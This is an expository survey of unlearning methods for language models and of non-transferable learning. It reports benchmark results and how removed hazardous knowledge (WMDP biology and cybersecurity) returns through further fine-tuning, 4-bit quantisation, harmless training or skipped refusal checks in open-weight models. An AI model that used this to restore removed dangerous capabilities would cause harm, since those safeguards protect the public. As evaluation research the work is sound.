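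Although the overall loss on MMLU was small, accuracy dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. Accuracy on college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU had removed introductory, harmless knowledge. They had collected harmless texts on both subjects to use as a retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia because the harmless texts taught the model some of what it was meant to forget. They didn't try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

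### Where the probability goes

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular wordings. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others, and neither method controls which. In the case that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss, paraphrases of the forgotten answer became more likely.

Suppose a model is asked the occupation of an invented author's father, and it gives "florist" a probability of 0.6, "flower seller" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. If training on the forgetting loss reduces the probability of "florist" to zero and the other answers keep their proportions, "flower seller" rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The loss would then indicate successful forgetting, but three in four sampled answers would still reveal the father's occupation.

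*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes both false successes and gibberish to this lack of control. One could add paraphrases to the forget set, but too few would leave the knowledge available and too many would damage knowledge the model should keep.

They propose to measure whether the model has any confident answer at all. A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. Their measure, the free energy, combines all the scores (here in its simplest form):

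> E = −log Σ e^z

A low E suggests that the model has a definite answer, and a high E suggests that it is choosing words more or less at random. Training raises E on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set, which leaves a gap. After training, the system computes E for each prompt and refuses to answer if E is on the high side of the gap.

Yang and colleagues' method combines erasure with refusal. Erasure alone tends to make a model produce nonsense, while refusal alone leaves the knowledge in the model, where someone could extract it. They report average gains of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models over earlier methods, across the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks.

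However, free energy is an imperfect sign of knowledge. Adding the same number to every score changes E but not the probabilities, so E could rise without any change in the model's answers. The refusal also depends on a check made when the model answers. Users of an open-weight model can skip this check, leaving only the erasure in place.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Shkabrii and colleagues designed a test in which the forgotten and retained facts are about the same people. They taught a small Llama model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their subjects. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19%, where guessing would score 12.5%. Tuning RMU's layers and settings did not eliminate this loss.

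The analysis of RMU's loss predicts this. If every sentence about a person leads to the same activation, the model can't answer any question about that person.

Their own method, PINT, kept accuracy on the subjects at 97% and removed the occupations about as well. It requires only that the activations stop predicting the next token. To measure this, take m positions in the forget set. For each pair of positions, compute how similar their final-layer activations are, then centre these values by subtracting the typical similarity for each position. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is then

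> HSIC = (1/m²) × (sum of centred similarities over all pairs with the same next token)

HSIC is high when positions that lead to the same word have unusually similar activations, from which the rest of the model can determine the word. PINT lowers HSIC on the forget set and uses much the same retention loss as RMU. Activations can still differ, so the model can respond differently to two questions about the same person.

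Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, looked for damage in harmless questions that merely appear near forbidden material. They placed a WMDP question in front of an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the answer to the second. These are percentages for Zephyr-7B:

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU alone | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
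| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

After RMU, the model scores almost as well as before on the standard exam, but it does little better than guessing on the same kind of question once a hazardous topic has been mentioned. In one example, it correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the question, its answer broke down into "This is a saaaa".

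RA², Ling and colleagues' own method, pushes forget-set activations towards nearby activations that the model produces on harmless text. Later layers can process these, so the model keeps working. To check that this was because of where the activations ended up, Ling and colleagues reversed the direction of the push and changed nothing else. WMDP biology and MMLU scores stayed within a point of their earlier values, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. This is good evidence that the destination matters independently of how much the model forgets.

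RA² reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. On the newer Qwen3-8B, it lowered the MMLU score from 72.9% to 66.6% and accuracy after a WMDP question from 73.0% to 50.6%. With RMU, they fell to 57.3% and 44.5%.

### How the methods compare now

For years, researchers tested unlearning methods on different data with different measures. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) put the main benchmarks into one code base and compared eight methods on ten measures. Xu and colleagues report that SimNPO ranked above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and usefulness. RMU suppressed memorised text more strongly but lost more usefulness. Gradient difference also suppressed it well but moved the model away from the retrained reference, which lowered its privacy score. Leaving privacy out of the combined score reversed the ranking in its favour. A developer who only wants to stop certain outputs could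 therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who must satisfy a deletion request.

Rankings also depend on tuning, since any method can be tuned to make a model forget more by damaging it more. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues accounted for this by testing about 2,400 settings across seven methods and eight benchmark tasks. For each method, they traced the best available trade-offs between forgetting and usefulness and measured the area under that curve. An area of 1 means a method reaches the forgetting target without any loss of usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. PINT was first or within 1% of first on six of the eight tasks.

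The gap was widest on the task that comes closest to testing for a trace of the data itself. The experimenters planted random noise in the training data, deleted it, and then tested whether the noise still correlated with the model's gradients. PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the model's usefulness, measured by how well it predicts ordinary text. The best other method kept 63%.

PINT also worked on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the models in most of these experiments. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The test covered only one subject, and the model is still much smaller than the leading ones.

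News articles were harder to unlearn. On MUSE, every method made the model lose at least a third of its usefulness before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained reference did. Word-for-word reproduction was easier to stop. With PINT, the model matched the reference and kept 91% of its usefulness, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU.

The team that developed PINT ran this comparison and designed one of its eight tasks. They did not include RA² or Yang and colleagues' method. On two small models, another method from the same month, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU. Several newer methods fairly clearly beat RMU, but which is best remains unsettled.

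### What each method can claim about the retrained reference

None of these losses contains the retrained reference, so a method's closeness to it has to be measured. How close a method appears depends heavily on the metric, as Ling and colleagues' results on the Harry Potter books in MUSE show. A leakage score near zero matches the reference, and a large negative score means that the model still shows signs of having been trained on the books.

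| Model | Questions about forgotten books | Questions about retained text | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Retrained reference | 29.2 | 69.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent with retention loss | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2 |
| NPO with retention loss | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.2 | −61.9 |
| RA² | 26.6 | 55.4 | −58.0 |

RMU and RA² score within three points of the reference on questions about the books, but on membership inference they are no closer to it than the original model, which had no unlearning. All four methods also lose knowledge that the reference keeps. On this evidence, none of them achieves example deletion.

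The evidence shows at most that gradient ascent passed near the reference model at some step, and finding that step requires having the reference for comparison. The evidence for NPO is somewhat better, because a statistical test on TOFU found no significant difference between its answers and the reference's. But the test used at most 300 questions, and NPO's leakage score on the books suggests that the result doesn't carry over to longer real texts.

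A model trained to refuse doesn't behave like the retrained reference model, which doesn't refuse. When asked what the parents of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti did, TOFU's reference model confidently replies that they were a doctor and a military officer. The correct answer in the training data is a florist and a game developer. A refusal would show that information had been removed. PINT at moderate strength answers that they were an actor and a professor of literature, which is the kind of mistake the reference model makes.

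PINT has a proof, though it concerns recitation and not the reference. Let EM be the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly, and EM₀ the share it would get right if its predictions had no connection with the actual next token. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

> EM − EM₀ ≤ C × √HSIC

where C depends on the model and can be computed for it. Lowering HSIC therefore limits how much forgotten text the model can reproduce, provided that C doesn't grow. On TOFU, EM₀ is only about 0.01. A model that had never read the answers would do far better than that, because grammar and the question itself give away many of the words. Pushing HSIC all the way to zero would therefore carry the model past the reference, and at high strength PINT's answers about the forget set do become less fluent.

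Concept removal should be judged against a model trained without any text on the dangerous subject. That model would still write fluently about viruses, so RMU's nonsense and the answers that circuit breaking cuts off clearly differ from what it would produce. It might also score above 25%, the level of guessing, on WMDP by reasoning from ordinary biology. Reducing the score to 25% may be a sensible safety target, but it isn't an estimate of what the comparison model would score.

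Ling and colleagues approximated the reference with a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. They tested 3,000 harmless questions, each following a WMDP question, and found that RA²'s answers were closer than other methods' answers to those of the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. They judged closeness on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which can badly distort large distances. Comparing the answer probabilities directly would give a more reliable result.

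## Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A language model that has stopped answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or its weights may still hold it. Researchers try to tell which with a relearning test, in which they train the model a little further. If the model can then answer questions about forgotten facts that were not in the new training data and could not be guessed from it, its weights must still have held those facts.

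### Testing facts that nobody retaught

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, which is 1948, then the weights should look the same as they would if the true answer had been 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

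> I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
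2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T, then test it on V.

A model doesn't learn the year of one event by learning the year of another, so training on T can't teach it the answers to V. But if unlearning only made the model avoid giving this kind of answer, training on T can undo the avoidance, and the answers to V will return too.

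Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 628 facts for T and 157 for V. The facts came from three sources: events of the twentieth century, exam questions in unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They then computed

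> recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sources. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing, the forgotten years were still largely recoverable.

Guessing inflates these rates somewhat, because the questions have four options and random guesses are right about 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, while a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 36%. The unlearned model's recovery rate would be about 81% if only accuracy above 25% were counted.

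To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger hid some in a model. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

But a low score on V doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering T might not help recover V. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on some problems improves performance on the others.

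Deeb and Roger found less recovery when the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning. For invented birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. TOFU and MUSE also rely on fine-tuned facts, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

### What a model that never knew would do

The main objection to relearning tests is that any capable model can learn a fact it is taught. *BLADE* (2026), for example, tests its own unlearning method by fine-tuning the model on the forget set, and reports that both BLADE and a competing method perform worse afterward. But a model that had never trained on the forget set would also learn from it, so fast recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it is faster than that model's learning.

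A model may answer questions correctly without having been taught the answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's reference model, retrained without the data to be forgotten, often gives correct answers about the forgotten authors.

The control is therefore the retrained reference, put through the same further training:

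1. Train a reference model without the forget set.
2. Train the unlearned model and the reference further on the same data, trying the same range of learning rates (the sizes of the training steps) on both.
3. Test both on forgotten examples that were not in the new data.
4. Take the difference between their scores as the evidence, instead of the unlearned model's improvement.

Deeb and Roger ran this control for the invented birthdays. A model not previously trained on any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, which is close to chance.

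In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned models with a retrained reference, using image classifiers because retraining them takes little compute. The forget set was 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. A retrained model recognises most ordinary pictures anyway, so forgetting those would have left little to recover. After unlearning by several methods, including SCRUB and circuit breaking, the models recognised about half of the forgotten pictures, much like the reference. They were then all fine-tuned on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the reference's hardly changed. The retain set contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the models can't have relearned them from it.

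In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether an unlearning method could pass by matching the reference's outputs almost exactly. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference on the English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the reference in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the reference did.

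A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same reference, learned Korean at about the same pace as the reference. All three had behaved almost identically beforehand, so the difference in learning speed came from their weights. This is a serious limitation of every test that only queries a model, including most benchmarks for language models, because a model can score perfectly and still have a good deal of hidden knowledge.

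Recovery can be misleading without a control. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, the team's online discussion of the same work, reports that in the arithmetic experiments even the reference model, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached 50% accuracy under the strongest relearning. An unlearned model that reached 50% under the same conditions would have shown no sign of hidden knowledge.

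Low recovery after relearning can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities. Recovery can also be low because the tester tried too few learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known methods it examined prevented relearning once the tester had tried enough learning rates.

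For knowledge from pretraining, the matching control would be a model pretrained on data with the subject filtered out. Without that control, results on WMDP are hard to interpret if the new training data covers the same subject. Deeb and Roger's test has less of this problem because it uses independent facts.

### Compression, harmless training and internal readings

Developers often compress a model through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation can reverse unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve usefulness retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

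The cause is rounding. Compression to N bits replaces each weight w in a block with

> Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1, so if unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.006, and the two values remain distinct. Unlearning usually makes small changes, because larger ones damage the rest of the model. MUSE, for instance, uses a peak learning rate about a thirtieth of the one used to train Llama 3 8B.

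The objection about reteaching doesn't apply here, since rounding involves no training data. Guessing may explain some of the 83% but probably not all of it, since MUSE's retrained reference scored only about half as high as the original model. Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten data. This reduces the recovery, but the results depend heavily on the settings.

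Fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring knowledge back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used a small Llama model that scored 0% on the forgotten facts after unlearning. Training on 10% or 30% of those facts restored much of the rest. With most unlearning methods, training on harmless data also restored much of what was forgotten. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten text restores more of it than training on text about the same topic. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

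A third kind of evidence comes from the model's activations. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on private details from the Enron emails, a public collection of about 500,000 company messages. It compared activations before and after unlearning and found that most methods had mainly changed the last layers and left the middle ones largely unchanged. Fine-tuning could then recover the details. When the researchers constrained several layers at once, fine-tuning still recovered 30.4% of the details.

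Such readings are weaker evidence than recovered answers. Much of the computation in middle layers is unrelated to the forgotten details, so these layers would probably stay similar in any useful model. Failing to find the knowledge in the activations doesn't prove it was removed, either. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read facts from activations, do badly on models unlearned with RMU, although suitable prompts can still recover answers from those models.

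### Making the change harder to reverse

These failures may have a common cause, which is that the methods change the weights too little. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that moved the weights least from the original model's were the easiest to reverse. When they added random noise to all the weights and then repaired the model on the retain set, the forgotten pictures were much harder to recover. But the methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

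Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, instead use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes in any direction have little effect. They minimise

> max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(w + δ) + λ × L_r(w)

where L_f and L_r are the forgetting and retention losses, w is the weights, and δ is a change that someone might make to them. At each step, the program finds the short move that would most quickly undo the forgetting, which is approximately

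> δ = ρ × g/‖g‖

with g the gradient of L_f. It then calculates the next training step as though somebody had already made that move. This is roughly the same as adding ρ‖g‖ to the forgetting loss, so the model settles where the loss is flat. A steep slope would give further training an easy way back.

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and fine-tuned the resulting models on a few texts from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B, which scored about 64% before unlearning:

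| Further training | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM makes recovery much slower, but training on 60 texts still restores most of the lost accuracy. This is expected, since SAM guards only against weight changes of length ρ, and further training can move the weights any distance. Increasing ρ too far makes the unlearning itself less effective. The model also becomes less useful. MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% in the original model to 44% after unlearning without SAM and 42% with it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on language and arithmetic, SAM gave poor protection over 500 steps of relearning.

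Lee and colleagues' own approach follows from their experiment with Korean. If a fresh network can learn a model's behaviour without inheriting its hidden knowledge, a developer can unlearn first and then train a new network to imitate the result. To save computation, their method, UNDO, only partly erases the old weights:

> new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model on ordinary pretraining text. A larger α removes more of the hidden knowledge, but the network takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

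Those results come from small models built for the purpose. With Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.9 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the damaged network too briefly, on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

### Minor components

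In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which part of the change made by unlearning is reversed by further training. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to Llama 3.1's activations on the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and are shared by many texts. The many minor components each account for little of the variation and carry more of what is specific to one text.

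Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Minor components recovered much less. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change in component k that T_r steps of relearning reverse:

> recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T_r)

Here σₖ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in the second.

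Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation's direction and the top few components before it computes the forgetting loss, so that training has to act on what is left. They combined it with two techniques that Sondej and Yang published in 2025. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers to right angles with their original values, much like circuit breaking. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes dominant components from the gradients. The table shows accuracy on V before and after training on T, using Deeb and Roger's design:

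| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The full combination kept MMLU accuracy within about 1.3 points of the original model's 65.1%. The model ended with about 20% of its original knowledge of cybersecurity, 4% of biology and 14% of dates, counting only accuracy above guessing. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested in 2024.

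CIR accounts for most of the gain. Adding MCU to plain MLP Breaking lowered the final cybersecurity score only from 55.8% to 52.0%, and RMU with MCU alone still ended at 53.9%. Judging MCU by the size of the rebound can also overstate its contribution. On cybersecurity, MCU cut the rebound from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning, and the final score fell by 5.6 points.

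The method's results also depend on whether it removes the direction of the average activation. When it did not, the final biology score was 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone. Hiding each fact separately could defeat a test that trains on T, so good results on that test need support from other tests. Xiao and colleagues leave compression and hostile prompts to future work.

### When the rest of the system remembers

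Removed information can also return without any change to the weights. Bogen and colleagues made this point about text pasted into a prompt, and Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on recovery through examples in the prompt. Whether such recovery is evidence that the weights kept the information depends on what the examples contain. If they give only other people's email addresses and the model then produces the forgotten one, its weights probably still held it. If the prompt contains the forgotten address, the model can copy it, and so could a retrained reference given the same prompt.

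Many deployed models receive such text automatically, through search tools and saved memories. Suppose a clinic removes a patient's diagnosis from its assistant's model. The clinic's search index may still contain a letter that mentions the diagnosis, and the assistant will find it when somebody asks. Even if the clinic deletes the letter, the assistant's memory may still contain a summary saved after an earlier conversation.

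The survey by Xu and colleagues treats a deployed system as a network of components, such as models, document stores, caches and memories, linked by routes that information can take. They count a removal as successful only if little of the target's influence remains on any required route, under any kind of access tested and at any scheduled time, while the system stays useful and unrelated information stays intact. For example, four routes, three kinds of access and two dates require 24 separate checks for remaining influence, and the claim of removal is unsupported if any check is missing.

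The later dates matter because updates can undo a removal. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all of a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned within 200 steps of fine-tuning, whichever unlearning method had been used. Applying the same unlearning update again lowered the accuracy once more, even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set. A company that hosts its own model could reapply the update after each round of fine-tuning, but it couldn't do so for copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Similarly, the operator can ask outside services to delete their copies of the data but often can't check whether they have.

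## Training a model to work in one domain and fail in others

Non-transferable learning (NTL) builds a restriction into a model's weights during training, rather than removing something from a trained model. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a way to protect models as intellectual property. Passwords and encrypted weights control who can run a model, but an authorised customer can still run it on anything. NTL is meant to restrict which data the model works on as well. In the paper's example, a company such as Meta trains a recommendation system on adults' data and doesn't want it to work for teenagers.

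Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a model to work in a source domain and fail in a target domain. In the standard setting, both domains have the same labels. For example, both might contain the digits 0 to 9, handwritten in one domain and photographed on houses in the other. The model should be about as accurate as an ordinary one on the source domain and no better than guessing on the target domain.

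A model trained in one domain often works in others too, because domains share structure. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST-M, a collection of handwritten digits on busy backgrounds. It correctly classified 91.3% of new MNIST-M images and 97.0% of the plain digits in MNIST, on which it had not been trained. When they used NTL to train it to fail on MNIST, its accuracy there was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on MNIST-M was 89.2%. On average across all 20 pairings of five digit collections, accuracy in the target domain fell by about 80% of its original value, and accuracy in the source domain fell by 1–2%.

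### The training objective

In their survey of the field, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, treat most methods as variants of one loss:

> L = (average error on the source domain) − λ × (average error on the target domain)

Training minimises L, so it lowers the source error and raises the target error, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula has the same form as NegGrad+, with the source domain in place of the retain set. It also has the same weakness, because the target error has no upper limit and can come to dominate training.

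Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore cap it. Write L_S and L_T for the errors on the two domains. The simpler version of their loss is

> L = L_S − min(1, 0.1 × L_T)

For a single example, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The cap takes effect when L_T reaches 10, which corresponds to p of about 0.00005. Above that, the second term is constant, so it no longer affects the weights.

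This version has a loophole. An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier on top, which turns those numbers into a label. Training could satisfy the loss by changing only the small classifier and leaving perfectly good features for the target domain underneath. Anyone with a few labelled target images could then train a new classifier on those features. The full loss therefore includes the distance between the two domains' features:

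> L = L_S − min(1, 0.1 × L_T × L_dis), where L_dis = min(1, 0.1 × MMD)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two collections of features are. Because L_T and L_dis are multiplied, the whole term is zero if the two domains' features coincide, however wrong the target answers are. The target error therefore contributes to the loss only if training separates the features.

The reasoning behind this comes from information theory. Let x be the input, z its features, y the label and n the domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove that

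> I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers who want a model to transfer try to make I(z; n) small, so that the features don't depend on the domain. NTL tries to make it large. Raising the target error lowers the last term and so raises the upper limit on I(z; n), but a higher limit doesn't force I(z; n) itself to rise. The MMD term acts on the features directly.

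### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

To compute the discrepancy, give every pair of features a similarity of e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Identical features have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. Then

> MMD = (average similarity within the source) + (average similarity within the target) − 2 × (average similarity between source and target)

Suppose each image has a single feature. Two source images have the values 0 and 1, and two target images have the values 2 and 3.

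- Within the source there are four pairs, counting each image paired with itself. Their similarities are 1, 1, 0.368 and 0.368, which average 0.684.
- The target values are also 1 apart, so their average is 0.684 too.
- The distances between source and target are 2, 3, 1 and 2. The similarities are 0.018, 0.0001, 0.368 and 0.018, which average 0.101.

The discrepancy is 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.101, or about 1.17. If the target values were also 0 and 1, all three averages would be 0.684 and the discrepancy would be 0.

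Moving the target values far away, to 10 and 11, raises the discrepancy only to 1.37, because the similarity between domains can't fall below zero. The discrepancy can then rise further only if each domain's features bunch together. It would reach its maximum of 2 if both source images had the same value and both target images shared a different, distant value. NTL has a similar effect on real networks. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025), which studies such networks as teachers for other models, describes the target data as forming a distinct cluster far from the source data.

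The measure compares the whole source collection with the whole target collection without using labels, so it can rise even as the source domain's cats and dogs become harder to tell apart. The separate source-error term has to prevent that.

### Pushing text features apart without target labels

The original method needs labelled target data, which can be expensive to collect. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, removed this requirement. Their method, UNTL, never measures the error on the target domain. It trains BERT, an early language model, to minimise

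> L = (source error) + β × (error of a domain classifier) − λ × min(c, MMD)

The domain classifier is a small network that uses BERT's features to predict which domain a text came from. Lowering its error creates a clear boundary between the two domains, while the discrepancy term, capped at c, increases the average distance between them.

The UNTL experiments used a task with three possible answers, in which a model judges how one sentence relates to another. The domains were magazine articles, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. After ordinary training on one domain, BERT scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others. After UNTL, it scored between 32.6% and 40.0% on them, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy on the source domain fell by about 1 point on average. The original NTL loss, which unlike UNTL uses target labels, performed about the same.

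The discrepancy term and the domain classifier both helped separate the domains. Averaged over all pairs, UNTL's accuracy was 77.4% on the source and 35.3% on the target. Removing the discrepancy term raised target accuracy to 43.1%. Removing the domain classifier left target accuracy almost unchanged but lowered source accuracy to 74.0%.

Zeng and Lu explain UNTL with a standard theorem about transfer between domains:

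> target error ≤ source error + ½ × (divergence between the domains) + constant

UNTL increases the divergence, which raises the upper limit on the target error. As with the information bound, this allows more errors but does not guarantee them, so the evidence that UNTL works comes from the experiments.

UNTL can also include a key that restores access to the target domain, so that one model can serve both ordinary users and paying members. One kind of key is a fixed sentence placed before the input. Zeng and Lu used "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." Training moves the features of target texts with this sentence towards the source features, and moves those of target texts without it away. With this key, target accuracy averaged 69.7%, about 5 points below the level after ordinary training. The other kind is an add-on network with 99,000 parameters, less than a thousandth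 of BERT's size. It restored target accuracy to 74.4%, about the level after ordinary training.

After UNTL, the model tends to give the same label to every target text. If 90% of the target texts had that label, the model would be 90% accurate without being able to classify any of them. Zeng and Lu acknowledge this and suggest that unbalanced target domains need a measure other than accuracy.

### When only source data exist

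An owner often can't predict where somebody will misuse a model. In the source-only setting, the owner has data only from the source domain and wants the model to fail everywhere else. Methods for this setting create stand-ins for the unknown target domains and train the model to fail on them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues generate the stand-ins with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Once the generator can imitate source images with chosen labels, they train it further to move its images away from the source until the discrepancy reaches a set distance. A classifier must still recognise the intended label, which prevents the images from turning into noise. They repeat this for five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5. Training would otherwise always move the images in the direction that increases the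 discrepancy fastest, so they also freeze different parts of the generator to obtain four directions. The resulting images surround the source domain and have the same labels but look slightly different.

A simpler way is to alter the source images directly. *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses strong augmentation, such as blurring, sharpening or inverting the bright parts of an image. A blurred image of an aeroplane still shows an aeroplane, so it can stand in for an aeroplane image from another domain.

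*Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) introduces DSO, a method that reweights the source images instead of making new ones. DSO looks for the weighting, within a set distance of equal weights, on which the model is furthest from failing. Suppose four images have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, where a high loss means that the model still classifies the image too well. With equal weights, the average loss is 2. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, it is 3.8, so training concentrates on the fourth image. The penalty shrinks to zero as the weights approach equality, because an equally weighted batch is the source domain, where the model should succeed.

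DSO takes little compute, but reweighting can't produce anything that the source domain doesn't already contain. Wang, Chi and colleagues prove a guarantee for domains outside the range of weightings they search, but it assumes that those domains contain the same possible inputs in different proportions. That assumption fails when the source is photographs and the target is pencil sketches. In their tests, DSO lowered target accuracy by 30 to 65 points for photographs of office objects taken in different ways, but only by 8 to 20 points when the domains were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The difference may be partly because ordinary models already do badly on such distant domains, which leaves less accuracy to remove.

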